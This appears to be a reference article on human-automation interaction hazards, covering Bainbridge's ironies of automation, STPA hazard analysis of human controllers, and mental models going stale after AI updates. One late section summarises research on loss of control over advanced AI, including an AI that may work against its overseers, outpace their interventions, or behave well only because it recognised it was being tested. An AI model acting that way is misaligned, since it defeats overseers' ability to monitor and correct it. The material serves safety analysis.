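# Human-automation interaction hazards in AI-enabled control loops

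## People as controllers in systems that contain AI

Human-automation interaction hazards are dangers that arise from how a person and a machine share a task. They can lead to an accident even when the machine has not broken and the person is competent. For example, a flight crew may expect the aircraft to do one thing while its software does another, or a nurse may dismiss a correct alert after a night of false ones. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, have long examined these hazards in cockpits, chemical plants and nuclear control rooms. Similar hazards now occur where AI analyzes medical data, drives cars or writes and runs code, because a person is still responsible for catching the machine's mistakes in most of these settings.

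### The control loop

Engineers describe a person who operates a system containing AI as a controller. A controller acts on a process, receives feedback about it and acts again, in a cycle called the control loop. In a handbook on hazard analysis, Leveson and Thomas (2018) divide the controller into a process model and a control algorithm. The process model is what the controller believes about the process, the automation and the surroundings. The control algorithm is how the controller chooses an action given those beliefs. A person's process model is usually called a "mental model", and training, written procedures and past experience shape the person's choice of action. Feedback keeps the process model up to date. When feedback is late, wrong, missing or misread, the controller's beliefs become inaccurate, and a sensible rule can then produce a dangerous action.

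For example, a nurse may be working at night on a surgical ward where one patient has a pump that delivers an opioid painkiller at the press of a button. AI software reads the patient's breathing rate and blood oxygen, and warns the nurse when it predicts that breathing will fail. The patient's condition is the controlled process. The nurse's control actions include pausing the pump, giving oxygen and calling a doctor. Feedback comes from the monitor, the patient's colour and answers to questions, and the software's warning. The nurse's process model includes beliefs about the patient (drowsy, but breathing well) and about the software (it gives a warning whenever the finger sensor slips). An error in either set of beliefs can lead the nurse to leave the pump running when it should be stopped.

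The pump is also a controller, since it determines when to release or withhold a dose. Leveson and Thomas draw such systems as a hierarchy, with the most authority at the top. An aircraft's automation commands the brakes and engines and takes commands from the crew, who take instructions from air traffic control. A controller's higher position gives it authority over those below but doesn't guarantee that they will follow its commands. Drawing the hierarchy can reveal faults, such as a controller that can act but lacks the feedback to choose the right action, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same equipment.

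### Which parts of the work the machine does

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a way to decide what to automate and how far. The model has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. On the ward, sensors measure the breathing rate, software turns it into a risk estimate, a person or machine decides to pause the pump, and a person or machine pauses it. A designer can automate any of these stages partly or completely. An older scale, from 1978, ranked whole systems on ten levels from fully manual to fully automatic, which hides the difference between a machine that only analyses and one that also acts. Parasuraman and colleagues also point out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

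How the work changes depends on the arrangement. AI may advise a person who is already looking at the case, flag a case to someone who was looking elsewhere, act while a person supervises, or act alone until it hands control back. The table applies these four arrangements to the ward.

| Arrangement | What the nurse must notice | What the nurse must decide | What the nurse must do |
|---|---|---|---|
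| AI advises: software recommends a dose limit | Signs that the recommendation does not suit this patient | Whether to follow, change or reject it | Set the limit |
| AI flags: software shows a breathing alert | The alert, and any decline that the software has missed | Whether the danger is real, and how urgent | Check the patient, then treat or dismiss the alert |
| AI acts under supervision: software adjusts the pump while the nurse watches | A growing gap between the dosing and the patient's needs | Whether to let it run, correct it or stop it | Change the settings or take over |
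| AI acts alone until it hands control back: software runs the pump and calls the nurse at its limits | The call, and the patient's condition at that moment | What has happened and what comes first | Take over the dosing at once |

Advice and flags look similar on a screen but fail in different ways. A nurse who asks for a recommendation already has the patient in mind and can compare the recommendation with the patient's condition, though people tend to rely on a machine's output instead of looking for evidence themselves (automation bias). A nurse who relies on flags may never look at a patient who isn't flagged.

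Nuclear engineers are considering most of these arrangements for the control room. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) describes AI that filters the flood of alarms during a disturbance, AI that suggests a diagnosis to the operators, and AI that bypasses the control room and runs the process directly, with operators able to interrupt it. Bye expects that ordinary industrial plants will still have to keep some form of human oversight, and asks whether there can be "human oversight without human insight".

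An AI agent's settings let users change how control is divided between themselves and the agent. An agent is an AI model that chooses its own steps and tools. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) lists writing and executing code and managing files among the current uses of agents. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, so it forms a control loop beneath the human one. Anthropic lets users set each kind of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". The company acknowledges that people sometimes stop paying attention to approval requests when a task involves dozens of actions. To address this, it offers a mode in which the user approves a whole plan at the start and can intervene while the agent carries it out. This reduces interruptions, but the user then has to notice if a step goes wrong.

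Experience also changes how people divide control with an AI agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes usage data in which experienced users shift towards automatic approval but also interrupt more often when something seems unusual. Digital Watch interprets this as a sign that they judge better when to step in. That may be right, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many bad actions users missed. The data do show that users move from checking each action beforehand to monitoring a stream of actions.

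*Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984), a report for the US Office of Naval Research, distinguishes decision aids from supervisory control. A decision aid answers questions and gives advice, but the operator still acts on the process directly. In supervisory control, the person sets subgoals and a computer works towards them through its own faster loop, so the person's commands pass through the computer before they affect the process. An AI that advises a nurse or flags problems while the nurse operates an infusion pump is therefore a decision aid, whereas a nurse overseeing an AI that doses the patient is exercising supervisory control.

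Sheridan gives the supervisor six tasks: planning, teaching the computer what to do, monitoring it, discovering when it has failed or finished, intervening, and learning from experience. Only intervening resembles the old manual job. In *Automation*, Sheridan holds that people and automatic machines do better together than either does alone, but admits that the proper human role in each setting is still hard to determine. The general claim is therefore little help in judging a particular design. A combination can only do better if the person can do the tasks that the design assigns.

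### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation undermines people's ability to do the two tasks it usually leaves them, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. She wrote mainly about process plants, where designers saw the operator as unreliable and tried to replace the operator with automation. They automated the tasks they knew how to automate and left the operator an arbitrary collection of the rest, often with little support.

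Operators need skill to take over from an automated system, and they lose that skill without practice. An experienced operator moves a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may have become a novice again. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing what happens. An operator also needs a current picture of the plant, which takes time to form. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. Takeovers also usually happen when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs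 more skill and a lighter workload than average, but is likely to have less skill and a heavier workload.

Monitoring is harder than it sounds. Laboratory studies of vigilance, going back to work by Mackworth in 1950, found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. They can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. More fundamentally, if a plant installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator has no good standard for judging those decisions. Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task".

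"Ironies of Automation" argues that automation makes the difficult parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts. The most reliable systems, which rarely need a person, may therefore need the greatest investment in training that person.

The argument has limits, some of which Bainbridge noted. In experiments by Ephrath and Young, people controlled a single simple loop better by hand, but in a busy cockpit simulator performance was better with an autopilot. Automation can also free attention. In another study, pilots reported planning less deeply under autopilot in abnormal environmental conditions but planning more in aircraft emergencies, when the autopilot left them free to think. The half-hour limit applies to watching a source on which little happens, which differs from the work of a nurse who walks between beds and answers alerts all night. The claims about skill and about judging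 a superior machine apply more directly to the ward.

The difficulties of supervising automation also arise with AI. Bainbridge was writing about computers that follow rules someone could in principle write out, and thought a person could not check those rules in real time. A learned model has no such list of rules to check, however much time the person has. Bye regards the inner workings of AI as a black box but thinks a system might still explain the grounds for its conclusions, which is roughly what a supervisor needs.

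Bye also asks whether people who have only ever monitored and reviewed will be able to intervene. He suggests what he calls a wild idea, which is to have a language model randomly mix bad advice with good so that operators have to stay alert. Bainbridge had considered a similar idea and rejected it because operators will not trust a computer if someone has deliberately raised its failure rate. Her own suggestions included a short period of hands-on control in every shift, simulator practice where that is impractical, and automatic systems that fail obviously instead of masking a fault until it is beyond control.

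### Losses, hazards and the four steps of STPA

Bainbridge's argument predicts trouble in general, but engineers need a procedure to find it in a particular design before anyone gets hurt. Leveson and Thomas's handbook teaches one called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which depends on three definitions. A loss is harm to something stakeholders value, such as a life, equipment or a mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. For example, a release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant is a hazard, and whether it kills anyone depends partly on the wind, which engineers can't control. An unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a given context. The definition includes context because hardly any action is always unsafe, and designers would leave out one that was.

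An analysis has four steps. The analysts first agree on the losses and hazards. They then draw the control structure, which shows the hierarchy of controllers and their commands and feedback. Next, they ask when each control action would be unsafe. Finally, they write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur or why a correct one would fail to take effect. In *Introduction to STPA*, Thomas (2020) works through the first step for a pain-relief pump like the one on the ward. The losses include death or serious injury to the patient and unrelieved pain, and the corresponding hazards are an opioid overdose and an under-dose.

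In the third step the analysts consider four ways in which a control action can be unsafe. Applied to the nurse's power to pause the pump, they come out as follows:

- The nurse does not pause the pump while the patient is taking in too much opioid.
- The nurse pauses it although the patient is breathing normally and needs the drug.
- The nurse pauses it too late, when a dangerous amount is already in the blood.
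- The nurse ends the pause too soon and the overdose resumes, or keeps the pump off too long and leaves the patient in pain.

An AI warning can affect every item on this list. A missed warning makes the first more likely, and a false warning makes the second more likely. But analysts cannot remove an item because a safeguard exists. STPA works from the worst case, so they must examine both the assumption that "the software will warn the nurse" and the assumption that "the nurse will catch the software's mistake". The drawback of this approach is that it does not estimate how often anything will happen.

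Older methods such as fault trees break a system into parts or chains of failures and combine the probabilities. They work well for equipment that wears out, but less well when every part meets its specification and the combination is still dangerous. Leveson and Thomas report that in all the comparisons they know of, STPA found every scenario that the older methods found and many others, at lower cost. This is best read as the developers' view, because Leveson devised the accident model behind STPA and the handbook points to workshop presentations for the evidence. The case for including people and software in the same diagram does not depend on this claim.

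### Why "human error" opens an analysis

In STPA, a nurse who fails to pause a pump has committed an unsafe control action. Analysts identify such actions in the third step and look for their causes in the fourth. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to leave "human error" and "brake failure" out of the list of losses because both are possible causes. An extension of the method examines the human controller's reasoning in more detail.

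The handbook describes a 2012 landing in Moscow that illustrates the difference. The pilots of a Tupolev airliner expected the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the runway, to deploy as usual. But the touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, so the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate and the reversers stayed shut. The crew commanded high engine power to stop sooner. Without the reversers, the power drove the aircraft forward, and it eventually hit a highway embankment. The action made sense to anyone who believed that the reversers were open, and a report that said only "crew applied power during landing" would leave this out. It is more useful to ask how the crew could have learned that the reversers were shut, and whether they would have had time to take it in.

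Knowing why people acted as they did can also change the repair. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the brake pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals did not break in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it comes to a halt, but the simulator's software did not show the dip, so pilots kept pressing, harder and for longer. The university could have punished the pilots, retrained them or bought stronger pedals, but none of these would have supplied the missing feedback. Leveson and Thomas recommend correcting the software.

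Treating the person purely as a source of error also overlooks the value of variation in human performance. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which takes up Bainbridge's theme, argues that the field tends to regard this variation as a liability to eliminate or control, even though its usual remedies (training, procedures, design and automation) would seldom work without it. The freedom that lets a nurse dismiss a correct alert also lets the nurse check on a patient who seems unwell when the screen shows nothing.

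## Analysing the human controller with STPA

Basic STPA will lead an analyst to the unsafe control action "the nurse does not pause the pump while the patient is taking in too much opioid", but it gives little help in explaining it. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* models every controller as having a process model and a control algorithm. In conventional software, an engineer can look these up in the code. With a nurse, the analyst has to reconstruct what the nurse believed and why leaving the pump alone seemed right.

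France, in *Engineering for humans*, a 2017 MIT master's thesis supervised by Leveson, objects that STPA requires analysts to look for the causes of human error but gives them little guidance on why people behave as they do. Many engineering teams lack that knowledge. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, notes that engineers often expect to spot the flaws that cause people to make mistakes simply because they are people too, and that this expectation has proved wrong.

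The need to analyse the human controller has also grown. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, observes that operators' mistakes have changed as they have moved to supervising automation. They now do the wrong thing because they are confused about the state of the system, and Leveson expects AI in process control to make this worse.

Thornberry's 2014 MIT thesis, *Extending the human controller methodology in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, had tried to fill the gap by adding two categories of cause to the three that analysts then used for human controllers. The first covers feedback that a person fails to detect or misinterprets. The second covers "affordances", the actions that a person's surroundings seem to invite, such as pressing a button at the wrong moment because it is within easy reach. Thornberry applied the enlarged scheme to a proposed air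 traffic manoeuvre and found further causes and some unsafe control actions that an existing analysis had missed. Three years later, France wrote that there was still no widely accepted, easy-to-use method for examining human behaviour with STPA.

### Three questions about an unsafe action

France's extension of STPA, Engineering for Humans, is meant for engineers who are not psychologists. It divides the human controller's work into three activities: updating beliefs from incoming information, holding those beliefs in a process model, and choosing an action. Analysts work backwards from the unsafe action, asking how the operator chose it, what the operator knew or believed about the system, and how the operator came to believe it.

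To explain the choice, analysts examine the operator's goals, including any that conflict with each other or differ from the designer's. They also consider the available alternatives and how time pressure, fatigue and workload affected the decision. Jens Rasmussen's distinction between skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour helps separate possible explanations. A nurse may silence an alert out of habit (skill-based), by applying a rule such as "if the finger sensor has slipped, ignore the alarm" (rule-based), or after reasoning about how an opioid will act on this patient (knowledge-based). Retraining might correct a bad rule, but would do less to change a habit reinforced by twenty false alarms a night.

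Beliefs come in three kinds. Beliefs about process state include which mode the machine is in, so mode confusion is an error of this kind. Beliefs about process behaviour concern what the machine will do next and how it will respond to a command. Beliefs about the environment cover everything around the process, including what other people are doing. On the ward, any of three false beliefs could lead a nurse to the same inaction: that the pump is already paused, that it will pause itself when the software gives a warning, or that a colleague is already at the bedside.

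To find out where a belief came from, the analyst examines the design of the feedback: what stands out on the display, what the operator expects to see and therefore monitors, and how much effort it takes to look up the rest. If the dose history is three menus deep, a busy nurse will probably consult it less often. Throughout, the analyst is trying to understand how an unsafe action could have looked appropriate to the person at the time. France and Thomas (2017), in *Engineering for Humans*, demonstrated the method on the pilots' control of pitch in the Air France 447 accident, but the automated parking example shows its parts more clearly.

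### The driver who does not brake

*STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) is a joint presentation by General Motors and MIT in which France and Thomas took part. It begins with one unsafe control action, in which the driver does not brake when the car is parking itself and the computer doesn't react to an obstacle.

The next step is to use the wording of the unsafe action to identify the beliefs that braking depends on. "Parking itself" gives whether the parking system is on or off, "doesn't react" gives whether the computer is responding appropriately, and "an obstacle" gives whether something is on a collision path. A driver who is right about all three has the information needed to brake.

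The analysts then suppose that each belief is false in turn. The driver may think the system is on when it is off. (A system that is off isn't parking the car, and Green and colleagues at one point reword the unsafe action to omit "parking the car".) The driver may also think that the computer is reacting properly and will brake by itself, or may fail to see an obstacle or to realise that the car is heading for it. The analysts also consider drivers who know that they are unsure about something. A driver who is unsure whether a pedestrian is behind the car may stop and check, which a driver who wrongly feels sure has no reason to do.

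Analysts need to explain how each false belief arose. For example, a driver may think the system is still on when it has just switched itself off, either because they missed the change or because they noticed it without understanding what it meant. To find more such cases, Green and colleagues have analysts consider automatic mode changes, earlier commands that the system ignored, and the phases of the manoeuvre. For beliefs about how the system behaves, analysts consider what the driver has seen it do in other modes or on past occasions.

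An analyst without the method would be most likely to skip the last step. Here the driver correctly believes that the system is on, that it hasn't reacted, and that an obstacle is in the way, but still doesn't brake. Green and colleagues suggest that the driver may not know that the brake pedal works while the system is on, may try to switch the system off instead, or may still be waiting for the computer to act.

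These problems need different fixes. A louder chime when the system switches off would help the driver who missed the change, but probably not the driver who heard a chime and couldn't interpret it. Neither a chime nor a better message would help a driver who thinks the pedal doesn't work. A car company that recorded all of these as "driver inattention" would be likely to add a warning and leave most of the problems unfixed.

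### Four designs and their lists

Green and colleagues applied the analysis to four versions of the parking system, numbered by the car industry's levels of automation, with two at Level 2. They counted the unsafe control actions they found for the driver and for the computer.

| Version | What the computer does | Unsafe driver actions | Unsafe computer actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Steers | 42 | 5 | 47 |
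| Level 2a | Steers and brakes | 41 | 13 | 54 |
| Level 2b | Steers, brakes, shifts gear and accelerates | 38 | 28 | 66 |
| Level 3 | All of these, and detects and responds to objects and events | 44 | 28 | 72 |

The computer's list grows more than fivefold as the computer takes over more of the work, but the driver's list barely changes in length. It shrinks by four items between Level 1 and Level 2b, then is longest at Level 3, where the driver does the least by hand.

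The overlaps between versions are more informative than the totals. Levels 2b and 3 share 32 unsafe driver actions, so the step to Level 3 removed 6 of the 38 on the earlier list and added 12, while the computer's 28 unsafe actions stayed the same. Between Levels 2a and 2b, 11 unsafe driver actions disappeared and 8 appeared. Automation replaced some possible mistakes with others, much as Bainbridge would have predicted, and a driver who moves from one version to the next can make new mistakes as well as familiar ones.

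The feature list also helps explain why the driver waits. Only the Level 3 version detects and responds to objects. A Level 2a car brakes automatically during the manoeuvre but relies on the driver to detect and respond to obstacles. A driver who has watched it brake several times could easily conclude that it will brake for a bollard too.

However, the counts do not measure risk, because each unsafe action adds one to the total regardless of how likely it is or how much harm it could cause. The totals also depend on how finely the analysts divide the actions, since "brakes too late" could be one entry or three. A car with 44 unsafe driver actions could well be safer than one with 38 if it seldom puts the driver in a position to commit them. France, whose thesis examines four versions of the same system, concludes that engineers can use the method to compare how designs affect safety through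 the operator's behaviour. That is reasonable if they compare the entries themselves, but the number of entries supports only the narrower conclusion that adding automation did not remove the need to analyse the driver.

### Truck drivers who ignore the signs

In the parking example, the human controller sits inside the machine and mostly shares the designers' goals. Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten (2021), in *Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations*, applied France's questions to truck drivers who have their own plans. In a busy Dutch port, container terminals sometimes close because of high winds, computer failures or lack of capacity. Trucks then queue outside and block the road to other terminals. The port puts up signs directing drivers to a holding area, but many drivers ignore them, and the road layout makes it impossible to force the trucks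 to leave.

Phillips and colleagues drew a control structure that included drivers, their employers, police, traffic controllers and parking staff, and found 92 unsafe control actions. They then used France's prompts to identify more than 400 loss scenarios. For example, drivers might not notice the signs, believe that the terminal was about to reopen, remember that queueing outside used to work, or hear from a colleague that they could still get in. The team derived 29 measures from these scenarios and expected the measures together to address them all.

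The expectation is untested, and there is little evidence about drivers. The team worked from port documents and three two-hour interviews with two representatives of port management. It answered the prompts about drivers' beliefs from its own understanding of their situation, and planned to interview drivers later. The approach has this weakness whenever analysts use it at a desk, because the prompts help them think of many possible beliefs but not find out which ones real drivers hold.

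Phillips and colleagues objected to France's model for a different reason. They argue that a person doesn't control a process the way a machine does, with sensors feeding an internal algorithm that triggers an action. France had acknowledged this. Fatigue, emotion, memories and guesses about what others intend all affect decisions, and people often proceed by trial and error, adjusting their strategy according to how far they are from their goal. This also makes the three questions hard to separate, because what a driver believes about the terminal is part of why the driver heads for it.

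They therefore tried a second set of prompts, based on Flach and Voorhorst's "meaning processing" account of cognition. This set replaces the three questions with one three-part question: what the person is trying to achieve, how the person represents the system, and which possibilities for action matter to that goal. The new prompts added some useful detail about the driver who heads for a closed terminal. A driver may go there just to check that it is closed. A driver who has made the trip many times may be on "autopilot" and not read signs. Others will first phone colleagues for a workaround or try to talk their way in. Phillips and colleagues concluded that drivers should above all be able to see that the holding area is the quickest way into the terminal once it reopens. That is a better idea than a bigger sign, because it gives the driver a reason to comply.

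It is less clear whether the new theory explains the result. The same people had already done a full analysis of these drivers, so a second look with any set of prompts might have added something. They also tested the new prompts on only one of the 92 unsafe actions. Phillips and colleagues concede that their approach takes more time and more knowledge of psychology than France's, which France designed to spare engineers that effort.

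Later work has taken up part of the objection. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) replaces the human control algorithm with a "decision-making process", since people don't follow fixed algorithms, but this renaming changes little by itself. The paper also describes how people update their beliefs using three levels from Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness, which are perceiving something, comprehending it and projecting what will happen next. The parking analysis already distinguished a driver who missed a change from one who didn't understand it. Projection gives analysts something new to look for, such as a driver who understands that the car isn't braking but misjudges how soon it will hit the wall.

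### A robot that holds the patient

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to MammoBot, a two-armed robot that supports people with little upper-body strength during a breast X-ray. Staff can't hold these patients in position because of the radiation. The robot has two human controllers, one of whom is the patient. The team used STPA only for what people might do, and looked for technical faults with a separate method built on guide words such as "omission" and "late".

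The operator model sets out assumptions about what a person knows, intends and does with the system. Possible causes of unsafe actions are missing or unclear feedback, a wrong mental model, and mistakes in outside information such as written procedures. The analysis covers eight stages of a robot-assisted X-ray examination and attributes each unsafe action to the radiographer or the patient. A radiographer might accept the patient's posture before it has settled, approve a movement plan without checking its safety margins, or trigger the X-ray too early. A patient might shift during positioning, not mention discomfort, or move away before the robot has returned to rest. The errors cluster in the stages where the robot works out the patient's posture and moves its arms.

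Analysing the radiographer and the patient separately is useful because their problems differ. The radiographer's errors tend to involve timing, attention and reliance on the automation, and the radiographer can learn from practice. A patient will meet the robot only about once every three years, possibly while anxious and in pain, and so will not gain enough experience to predict accurately what it will do next.

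Stefanakos and colleagues also list seven "common user errors" that can occur at any stage:

- missing a step
- receiving unclear feedback
- misreading a status indicator
- acting too early or too late
- over-trusting the automation
- having a physical or cognitive limitation
- misinterpreting instructions

These are useful as prompts, but the label is poorly chosen, because unclear feedback is a fault in the machine and a weak arm is the reason the patient needs the robot.

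The design changes are better than the label suggests because they mostly avoid asking people to be more careful. The original specification required the robot to respond to the radiographer's commands within a second. In the revised version, the robot first checks that start-up is complete, the posture is valid and the patient is ready, and the one-second limit applies only after that. New requirements add a settling period after each change of posture and a fresh check after any interruption. However, software now has to judge whether a patient is still enough, and if it is wrong, a tired patient may stay in the robot's arms for longer. The software therefore needs its own analysis as a controller. So far the team has tried the prototype only on a weighted mannequin and one of its own members, so it is still unclear how often patients and radiographers would make any of these errors.

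### When the person is too slow

The parking driver, the truck driver and the radiographer all work at roughly the speed of the process they control. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) applied the method to people in charge of advanced AI, where this may not hold. They consider wrong timing and wrong duration, two of the four ways a control action can be unsafe, especially hard to prevent because an AI may process information and act much faster than the person overseeing it.

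They argue that a person who can't respond to feedback as it arrives has to act on a prediction instead. A fast and complex AI is hard to predict, so the person will often stop it too late or stop it when nothing is wrong. If the system is also working against the person, possibly without the person knowing, whichever of them can observe, decide and act sooner has the advantage.

An overseer may understand exactly what an AI agent is doing and choose the right command, but still act too late to prevent the damage. This problem differs from a false belief, such as that of a driver who wrongly thinks the parking system is on, which better feedback can correct. The overseer has to notice the problem, interpret it, decide what to do and carry out the command before the harm becomes irreversible, and training can shorten only part of that process. Designers therefore have to rely on earlier measures,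 such as limiting what the AI may do without approval, slowing it down, or giving another automatic system the power to stop it. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) similarly found that, for coding agents, delays in monitoring and intervention can make otherwise valid control actions ineffective.

Barrett and colleagues also describe how an overseer's process model goes out of date. An update may give the AI new abilities while the safeguards are still designed for the old ones. The AI may meet conditions unlike those in its training and behave in ways that testing did not reveal. It may also have behaved well in tests because it recognised them as tests. Barrett and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to flag bomb threats in chat messages, while officers check samples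 of the messages it flags and those it doesn't. An officer who adds a single search term may disrupt the agent's detection of other threats without being able to tell from the change itself.

In one of their scenarios, the people in charge of an AI may see that they ought to take it offline but decide against it, because the organisation depends on the system for income or for a critical service. This resembles the case of the parking driver who has every belief right and still doesn't brake, and improving a display won't change the decision.

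These findings come from reasoning about a simplified control loop. Barrett and colleagues did not measure reaction times, and they describe their table of causes as preliminary. They also left out arrangements in which AI assists the human controller, so the work applies more to a nurse supervising an automatic pump than to a nurse reading a recommended dose. Within those limits, the speed problem is hard to dispute because it arises whenever the machine can do irreversible harm faster than a person can respond.

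### Disagreement, volume and missing probabilities

Two competent teams can analyse the same system with STPA and produce different results. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge this about their own work and consider it normal for qualitative methods, which in their view make an analyst's judgements open to inspection but do not eliminate them. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) attributes some of the variation to the control structure, which analysts draw from their own perspectives and on which the later steps depend. That study did not give several teams the same system and compare their results, which would test this directly. Human controllers probably increase the disagreement, because engineers have to infer what a person believes and cannot check it as they would a wiring diagram.

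Thomas (2023), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, proposes a more formal way of writing scenarios, partly to make the results depend less on who does the analysis. Harrington builds on it to extend France's work from operators to managers and regulators. Each unsafe action gets four high-level scenarios, which analysts then fill in with specific causes. For example, if the US Food and Drug Administration fails to audit a company whose medical devices perform below standard, one scenario is that the performance reports showed the problem correctly and the agency still didn't act, and another is that the reports never showed it. The fixed starting points make gaps easier to find, but they don't reduce the work. The port's 92 unsafe actions would require 368 high-level scenarios, and analysts would still have to add the specific causes.

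*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) reports an experiment at the University of Stuttgart in which 21 students used STPA and two older methods to find safety requirements for software. STPA was the most thorough but took the most time. The result supports Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA finds more, but not their claim that it does so at lower cost. An experiment with students analysing software is weak evidence about experienced analysts studying human controllers, but the extensions for such controllers add questions to the method, so they are unlikely to make it quicker.

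STPA deliberately omits probabilities. Leveson defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the limits on a system's behaviour, rather than by how likely and how severe a failure would be. Some systems also provide little data for estimating probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues point out that a catastrophic loss of control over AI has never happened, so there is no past rate to use.

Deciding which problems to address first is difficult. Stefanakos and colleagues graded the technical deviations in their robot from "high" down to "annoyance" by how serious and immediate the consequences would be, but not by how often they would occur. The Dutch port has 29 measures and presumably can't pay for all of them at once. To find out which ones keep the most trucks off the road, its managers would have to try some and count the drivers who still ignore the signs.

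## Outdated beliefs and lost skill

France's method requires the analyst to ask how an operator came to hold a false belief. Sometimes the belief was sound when the operator formed it. A process model is degraded when it contains a belief that was once adequate but no longer is. For example, a nurse may learn over a year that the breathing software never misses trouble in elderly patients, and so check on them less often. That is reasonable until the hospital installs a new version that misses some.

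Two other failures can look like an outdated belief. A nurse may think that the software tracks heart rhythm when no version ever did. Another nurse may know what the software does but have a lapse of attention and not look at the screen for ten minutes at four in the morning. The analyst can tell these failures apart by asking the nurse what the software does. After a lapse, the answer will be correct. If the answer is wrong, the analyst can check whether it used to be correct. Better initial training would correct the mistake about heart rhythm, and a lighter workload might prevent the lapse. Neither would help a nurse with an outdated belief, who needs to hear what has changed.

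Users' beliefs about the machine go out of date because the machine changes, users seldom find out when it was wrong, or users lose the skill they once used to judge it.

### Updates that improve the AI and harm the team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses AI to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. Its developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients.

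As a hypothetical example of how this could do harm, suppose the doctor has 1,000 patients, 400 of them elderly. The doctor accepts every prediction about the elderly patients and checks every prediction about the others. Checking catches four errors in five and never overturns a correct prediction.

| | Old version | New version, doctor unaware | New version, doctor informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors on 400 elderly patients | 0 | 20 | 20 |
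| AI errors on 600 younger patients | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Patients the doctor checks | Younger | Younger | Elderly |
| Errors the doctor catches | 40 | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong final decisions | 10 | 20 | 4 |

The new version makes 30 fewer errors, but the unaware doctor makes twice as many wrong decisions. A doctor who had caught fewer than 30 of the original 50 errors would make fewer wrong decisions with the new version, even without knowing about the change.

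Bansal and colleagues tested the effect in a game. Online workers judged whether 150 box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. They could accept the advice, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or pay for a perfect answer and earn nothing. Accepting everything also earned nothing on average, so workers could profit only by learning where the AI failed, such as on blue squares. Halfway through, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. Workers did better when the update introduced no new errors, for example when the AI failed only on small blue squares. When the errors moved to objects on which workers had learned to trust the AI, workers did worse than they would have with no update.

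The game isolates the effect well because no worker could become an expert on the objects. It is weaker evidence of how large the effect would be in a hospital, where doctors have their own expertise and errors have different consequences.

To measure how far an update disturbs what users have learned, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both versions get right) ÷ (cases that the old version got right)

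A score of 1 means the update introduces no new errors. In the invented example, the old version was right about 950 patients and the new one is right about 930 of those, so the score is 0.98. The score is high even though the update doubled the wrong decisions, because it counts every patient equally and the new errors all fell where the doctor had stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues also give a stricter definition, under which an update must stay right in every case where the old version was right and a particular user trusts the AI. The new version fails that test on 20 patients. But a developer with thousands of users can't easily find out when each of them trusts the AI.

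Standard training does little to protect compatibility. Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of models, one on 200 examples and the other on 5,000, to predict reoffending, loan default and death in hospital. In one pair that predicted deaths, the model trained on 5,000 examples was clearly better at separating patients who died from those who survived, but the compatibility score was only 0.40. A model trained on 200 examples is a crude starting point, so a routine update may well be less disruptive.

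A model can also become less reliable without any update. It still gives the same output for the same input, but the patients or the way staff record their data may change. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, calls this silent drift and gives the example of a sepsis model whose decline went unnoticed in routine use. An outside evaluation gave it an area under the curve of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. That result doesn't by itself prove decline, because the model may never have worked well on those patients. In that case, anyone who trusted it there was wrong from the start.

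### Errors that users never hear about

Workers in the game found out after every object whether they had been right, but hospital staff often don't. A nurse who pauses a pump after a warning can't learn whether the patient would otherwise have stopped breathing. If a doctor and an AI both miss a growth in the bowel, the mistake may stay hidden until a cancer appears years later.

The errors that users see can also mislead them. In the invented example, the doctor keeps checking younger patients after the update and now finds no mistakes. The AI seems to have become perfect when wrong decisions have actually doubled, so the doctor may start to check even less.

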